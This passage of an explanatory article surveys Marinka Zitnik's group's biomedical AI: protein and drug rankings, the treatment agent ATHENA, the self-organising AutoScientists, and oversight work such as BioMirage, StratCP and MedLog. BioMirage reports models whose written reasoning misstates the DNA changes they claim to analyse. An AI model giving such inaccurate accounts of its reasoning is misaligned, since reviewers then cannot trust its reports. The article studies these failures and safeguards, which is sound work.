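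In Parkinson's disease, a protein called α-synuclein builds up in brain cells. PROTON ranked human proteins by how likely they are to interact with α-synuclein and to have a genetic link to the disease. Noori and colleagues compared this ranking with six large experiments, leaving out proteins that the graph already linked directly to α-synuclein or the disease. In five of the experiments, the hits were significantly concentrated near the top of the ranking. They were more concentrated there than in a ranking from random walks through the graph in all six. PROTON can therefore recover laboratory findings from indirect connections, though the team acknowledges that it may also favour well-studied proteins, which have more links.

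The group then trained PROTON further on 28 pesticides associated with Parkinson's and 100 random ones, and used it to rank 696 pesticides. They tested the ranking on four pesticides that earlier experiments had found toxic to a patient's neurons. Endosulfan ranked ninth, two others ranked 118th and 119th, and the fourth fell outside the top quarter. A random ranking would place at least three of the four in the top quarter about one time in twenty.

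For the laboratory test, the team considered the 200 drugs that PROTON ranked highest for bipolar disorder. A language model and then human experts picked out promising ones, and the team chose calcitriol, the active form of vitamin D, which PROTON had ranked 114th of 8,160. They treated cortical organoids with it for a week. These small clumps of brain tissue were grown from the cells of five patients, and the team compared them with organoids from four healthy people.

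Before treatment, 512 proteins differed between patients' and healthy organoids. Calcitriol changed 633 proteins in the patients' organoids, including 73 of the 512. In these 73 proteins, four of the five treated samples resembled healthy organoids more than untreated ones.

This shows that calcitriol affects human brain tissue, and perhaps that it reverses part of the difference. But the team selected the 73 proteins by comparing the same untreated samples with both healthy and treated ones. Any random error in the untreated samples would affect both comparisons in the same direction, making calcitriol seem to restore normal levels. Organoids also have no moods, so the experiment cannot show whether calcitriol relieves mania or depression.

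**Alzheimer's disease.** The clinical test used the records of 610,524 patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston. The team took eight highly ranked drugs that doctors already prescribe for other conditions and compared patients who received each drug with patients who had the same condition but did not receive it. Five were associated with a lower risk of dementia over seven years. The reduction was 37% for the eye-disease drug aflibercept, 30% for the diabetes drug dapagliflozin, and 17%, 11% and 4% for three blood-pressure drugs.

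Such records can show an association in real patients, which organoids cannot, but not that the drug caused it. The analysis adjusted only for age and sex, so the treated patients may have been healthier or had better care to begin with. Such differences probably explain the aflibercept result, because doctors inject the drug into the eye, so a large effect on the brain would be surprising. The team also did not run the same analysis on drugs that PROTON ranked low. Without that comparison, which the slime mould experiment also lacked, it is hard to know whether five out of eight is a good result.

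## AI agents for biomedical research and Zitnik's views on their risks

TxGNN and PROTON rank drugs or proteins, and people decide what to do with the rankings. An AI agent, by contrast, is a language model that plans steps, calls tools such as databases or other models, and acts on the results. Zitnik and her group set out their ideas about such agents in 2024 and have since built several.

### What an AI scientist is

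Zitnik conceived *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (Gao, Fang et al., *Cell*, 2024) and wrote it with eight co-authors. They describe AI scientists as systems "capable of skeptical learning and reasoning" that combine AI models, biomedical tools and laboratory equipment. Such a system should propose hypotheses, look for flaws in them, estimate its own uncertainty and use that estimate to choose what to learn next.

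The paper grades agents on how well they form hypotheses, carry out experiments and reason about the results. An agent's overall level is the lowest of its three grades.

| Level | Who forms the hypothesis | Who plans the tasks | Who does the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no agent | Scientist | Scientist | Scientist |
| 1: assistant | Scientist | Scientist | Agent |
| 2: collaborator | Scientist proposes, both refine | Agent | Agent |
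| 3: scientist | Both together | Agent | Agent |

For example, a scientist might suspect that a drug helps only some people with epilepsy. A Level 1 agent would run the genetic analysis the scientist asked for. A Level 2 agent would choose the data sets, predict which patients benefit and check the prediction in laboratory tests. In 2024 the team knew of several Level 1 agents and none at higher levels.

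People stay involved even at Level 3. One reason is that language models learn to produce text like their training data, which does not contain truly new hypotheses. Another is that a laboratory accident, such as a contaminated procedure, is more dangerous if nobody is watching.

Gao and colleagues also worry about agents that state errors confidently and pass them on to other agents, and about people who use agents to find hazardous substances. An agent that misread a request in a well-stocked laboratory could mix volatile chemicals or release a pathogen. Over time, scientists could also come to rely on agents, lose their own expertise and become unable to supervise them.

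The team would at first allow agents only a restricted set of actions, with none that could kill people. Someone should check an agent's plan before the agent carries it out, and the agent should stop or call in a person when uncertainty is high. This last safeguard is hard to build because the team knew of no established way to measure uncertainty in these models. The team also wants expert committees to set standards that governments can base regulation on, including how much human oversight is necessary. These standards should be as international as possible, so that risky work does not move to countries without rules.

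### How ATHENA answers a treatment question

*TxAgent* (2025) introduced an agent that answers questions about treatments. *An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe* (Gao, Noori and colleagues, 2026) presents its successor, ATHENA-R1. It covers every drug the FDA has approved since 1939. Its 212 tools look up approved uses, interactions, side effects and other facts in biomedical databases and in FDA labels, the official prescribing information for each drug.

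In one example, a 77-year-old man has type 2 diabetes and early kidney disease. He takes metformin for diabetes, along with an ACE inhibitor and hydrochlorothiazide, which both lower blood pressure. The kidneys remove metformin from the body, so in kidney disease it can build up and contribute to lactic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood.

To adjust his treatment, ATHENA first identifies what information is missing and picks tools that can supply it. It can call several at once, so it examines the ACE inhibitor, hydrochlorothiazide and possible alternatives in parallel. The results determine what it does next. It finds no interaction between metformin and calcium-channel blockers, another type of blood-pressure drug, and drops that concern. A clinician then interrupts to ask whether lactic acidosis is a significant risk with the man's kidney function. ATHENA calls more tools,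 combines the evidence and makes its recommendation. A doctor can check its record of what it looked up and how it used the results.

### How the team trained ATHENA

The team had other AI agents generate the worked examples because writing enough of them by hand would take too long. The examples cover 85,340 treatment tasks and contain 177,626 reasoning steps and 281,695 tool calls. TxAgent's training data has the same counts, so ATHENA was probably trained on the same examples.

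The team first trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, to imitate these examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which ATHENA attempted tasks with the real tools and became more likely to make the kinds of attempt that scored well. An attempt scored well if it reached the right answer in a valid format, gathered evidence over several steps, gave the tools inputs that fitted the case and avoided repetition. On a test of 456 patient cases, accuracy rose from 39.2% for the original model to 66.5% after imitation and 74.8% after reinforcement learning.

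### How well ATHENA performs

The table shows accuracy on those patient cases and on 3,168 questions about individual drugs approved in 2024, which the team had left out of training.

| Model | Drug questions | Patient cases |
|---|---|---|
| ATHENA | 94.7% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5 | 76.9% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.8% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3 | 48.7% | 39.2% |

ATHENA has two scores on the patient cases because the models gave free-text answers, and a language model then matched each answer to one of the multiple-choice options. ATHENA scored 82.9% when GPT-5 did the matching and 74.8% when ATHENA matched its own answers. The lower score is only 2.6 percentage points, or about 12 cases, above GPT-5's score, a difference that could be due to chance.

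The test also favours models that can look things up, because the team wrote the questions from FDA labels. But access to the tools did not help GPT-5, which scored 72.2% without them. When tool use was optional, GPT-5 called tools on 1% of the patient cases and scored 66.9%. When the team required tool use, it scored 70.2%. Training in how to use the tools therefore seems to matter, though models newer than GPT-5 (2025) may need less of it.

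In a blinded comparison, 23 evaluators from rare disease organisations made 110 assessments of paired answers. They preferred ATHENA's answers about 95% of the time for how easy the reasoning was to follow, and 57% to 66% of the time on criteria such as accuracy and completeness. The other answer usually came from Qwen3-8B, the model ATHENA was built from. The result shows that the tools and training helped, but not that experts prefer ATHENA to the best alternatives.

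Three physicians also rated ATHENA's answers on three real hospital cases. In one, a woman with a mechanical heart valve who was taking the blood thinner warfarin developed an infection after a knee replacement. Specialists had recommended the antibiotic levofloxacin. ATHENA warned that levofloxacin interacts with warfarin and suggested other antibiotics. The physicians' average ratings were 2.75, 3.63 and 4.25 out of 5.

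Another patient had severe asthma and needed a beta-blocker after a heart attack. ATHENA ruled out propranolol because it can narrow the airways, but included carvedilol among its three suggestions. This is a serious mistake because carvedilol blocks the same receptors in the airways, and its FDA label says not to give it to people with asthma. The three physicians' average ratings of the answer were 2.17, 4.38 and 4.75. Access to the labels did not prevent the error, and a readable record of the reasoning does not ensure that reviewers will mark down such errors.

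Finally, the team had ATHENA predict side effects that might arise from particular combinations of two diseases and a drug. They tested six predictions in the records of 5.4 million patients of Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, and found statistically significant associations for three. Among people with high blood pressure and gout, those on beta-blockers had higher odds of acute kidney failure (odds ratio 1.84) and of high blood potassium (1.78). Among people with diabetes and heart disease, DPP-4 inhibitors, a type of diabetes drug, were associated with liver cancer (1.48).

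The kidney and potassium results are not independent, because failing kidneys cause potassium to build up. Poor kidney function can also cause gout and affect whether a doctor chooses a beta-blocker, but the analysis did not adjust for it. The team lists poor kidney function among the most likely sources of remaining bias. They found no raised risk when they paired the same drugs with unrelated conditions, but that check would not reveal a bias specific to the kidneys.

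Gao and colleagues describe ATHENA as a research system, not a tool for bedside use. ATHENA does not report the uncertainty of its outputs, so it lacks one of the safeguards Zitnik and her co-authors called for in 2024.

### AutoScientists

ATHENA works alone on a question that someone gives it. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) instead built a team of agents that organises its own experiments. Usually three agents propose experiments and six run them, with no central planner. The agents post proposals on a shared forum, criticise them before using computing time on them, and form groups around the most promising. They also log failures so that others do not repeat them. If a group stops making progress, the agents reopen the discussion and can regroup.

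The experiments are all computational. In each one, an agent changes a program, trains a model and measures the result. On 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, AutoScientists reached an average leaderboard percentile of 74.4, compared with 66.1 for Autoresearch, a single agent with the same language model and computing budget. The standard errors are 6.2 and 7.4, so this lead is uncertain. The result is stronger for predicting how mutations affect proteins, where a method the agents developed on one data set raised the average rank correlation across all 217 data sets in a standard benchmark from 0.657 to 0.700.

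### Evidence on failure and oversight

**BioMirage.** A model can give the right answer without using the evidence it is supposed to use. Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, tested this on six language models that also take in data on DNA, proteins or cells. Their project, BioMirage, has four tests:

- Scramble one input and see whether performance drops.
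- Combine data on one gene, protein or cell with text about another, and see which the model follows.
- Check whether a simple model can predict the answer from the biological data alone.
- Compare the model's written reasoning with its inputs.

BioReason, which predicts diseases from genetic variants, was right 84.7% of the time whether its DNA data was intact or scrambled. When the DNA and the text pointed to different diseases, it followed the text in 97.9% of cases. BioReason-Pro, which predicts what proteins do, followed the text in 99.7%. The DNA and protein data did contain useful information, since simple models could predict the answers from it. BioReason's written reasoning also misstated which DNA letters had changed. More training made both models more accurate without making them rely more on the biological data.

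The other four models did use their biological inputs. For example, ChatNT's accuracy at recognising one kind of site where cells cut RNA fell from 98.8% to 50.2%, about chance, when the team scrambled the DNA. Zitnik Lab's answer to whether such models use their biological inputs is "Often not", but two of the six failed to use them.

Even an accurate model can make most of its errors on the patients for whom doctors act on its advice. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* (February 2026) introduces StratCP, a method that can be added to an existing model. Doctors first set a maximum error rate, such as 5%. StratCP compares the model's confidence about each new patient with its confidence about past patients whose diagnosis is known. It then selects patients for immediate action so that, on average, no more than 5% of the predictions for them are wrong.

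For the remaining patients, StratCP gives a set of possible diagnoses that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%, and doctors can order more tests. These patients are harder to diagnose than average, so StratCP calculates the sets using only past patients it would also have deferred.

One test concerned a mutation that helps doctors classify brain tumours. Of the patients StratCP selected as having the mutation, 4.6% did not have it, compared with 9.6% for a standard method. In a test with 39 eye conditions, StratCP selected about 119 patients for action, compared with 98 for the standard method, and both stayed within the 5% error limit. The guarantee depends on new patients resembling the past ones, so a hospital needs diagnosed cases from its own setting and may need to recalibrate as its patients change.

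Hospitals have no standard way of recording what their AI systems do. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose one called MedLog, modelled on the event logs that computer systems keep. Each time someone uses a model, MedLog creates a record with nine fields: a header, the model, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, intermediate steps, outputs, outcomes and feedback. The team first published the idea in October 2025, and by June 2026 four pilots in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam had produced about 3.1 million records.

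In Bern, MedLog monitored a model that warns intensive-care staff of circulatory and respiratory failure. The records showed that 16.5% of its alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors are already paying close attention, so the team stopped sending those alarms to physicians. The records also revealed a fault that staff could not see, in which the predicted risk fell as more time passed since a patient's last laboratory test, even for patients who were about to deteriorate. In another pilot, predictions of whether patients would attend got worse during severe weather. A hospital without records may never notice such failures, though a log cannot prevent them, and it is often hard to tell whether an AI recommendation led to a given outcome.

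### Zitnik's public statements

In the autumn 2024 interview with Pesheva, Zitnik said her greatest hope was that AI systems could eventually make Nobel-worthy discoveries and lead to better medicines, especially for diseases with few or no treatments. Her greatest fear was that researchers would "focus too narrowly on diseases for which we already have a lot of data". This could worsen health inequalities, because the best-understood diseases would attract still more data.

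She also rejected the ideas that AI will completely replace people, that it never makes mistakes and that it is always a black box. "AI systems are not drop-in replacements for human ingenuity and creativity," she said. She thought AI might remain incapable of moral reasoning and of appreciating creativity.

While still an assistant professor, she appeared on the ASEF Podcast with Ivan Bratko, who pioneered AI research in Slovenia. They discussed access to data, privacy and whether AI can become conscious.

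Zitnik Lab describes two *Nature* articles from October 2025 on related problems. One covers sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree too readily with their users, and what it could mean for medical research. The other, a guide to AI agents, covers her group's work on evaluating hypotheses, the difficulty of benchmarking agents, and ToolUniverse, the group's open platform of scientific tools for agents. The lab's descriptions summarize articles about the field and are not statements by Zitnik.

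Her Overton Prize keynote was called "Foundations of Human-AI Co-Science". In the abstract, published in ISCB's *Distinguished Keynotes*, she defines AI scientists as systems that "reason, hypothesize, and experiment alongside human researchers". She divides their work into understanding disease, discovering treatments and reasoning about which treatment to use.

The abstract uses the term "AI scientist" more loosely than the 2024 paper did. The paper called the AI scientist "aspirational" and reserved the name for Level 3, which no agent had reached. By 2026 Zitnik was applying it to existing systems that use tools to reason about treatments, such as ATHENA. ATHENA would probably be at Level 1 on the 2024 scale, because its hypotheses combine existing knowledge.

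In November 2026, the lab's news page listed two pieces with titles about which open questions in cancer research AI is best placed to address and whether an AI "co-scientist" can accelerate the field. Zitnik leads a team that aims to build such a co-scientist, according to Cancer Grand Challenges' *Biologia Ex Machina*. Also in November, The Cancer Letter's *Cancer Grand Challenges awards $10M to research team aiming to develop AI* (2026) reported funding for a project to develop AI co-scientists. Her team is a likely recipient because its aim is almost the same, but other teams may have competed for the award.

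### Experiments and trials as a limit

A common argument against high hopes for AI in medicine is that ideas are not the main bottleneck. If a drug takes twelve years to reach patients and researchers spend two of them finding it, an AI that found it instantly would still leave ten years of tests and trials. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however good the hypothesis.

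Zitnik (2026) accepts much of this in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. In mathematics, AI can generate huge numbers of candidate solutions because checking each one takes almost no effort. In biomedicine, each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative". AutoScientists has the same advantage as AI in mathematics because it can test an idea by training a model. An agent that proposes drugs may wait months for a result, and the result may be ambiguous.

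Zitnik proposes connecting AI with laboratory and clinical tests in a continuous loop. AI would review hypotheses as results come in and record which hypothesis each result bears on, while scientists choose which experiments to run. She acknowledges that this loop is still "often anecdotal" and that agents will need to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback.

The loop could improve the choice of which drugs to test, though it would not shorten a five-year trial. If one in ten drugs succeeds in trials and better selection raises that to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines. It is unknown whether AI can improve selection that much. Her group's tests on organoids, health records and physicians' ratings are steps towards an answer, but only trials can show whether the drugs its models select succeed more often.

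Andrea Califano, a Columbia researcher known for mathematical models of what drives cancer, thinks the future AI enthusiasts foresee is probably decades away, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *It's Time to Teach AI Some Biology*. He believes AI models in biology need a fundamental rethink and has proposed 15 important biological problems on which to test them.
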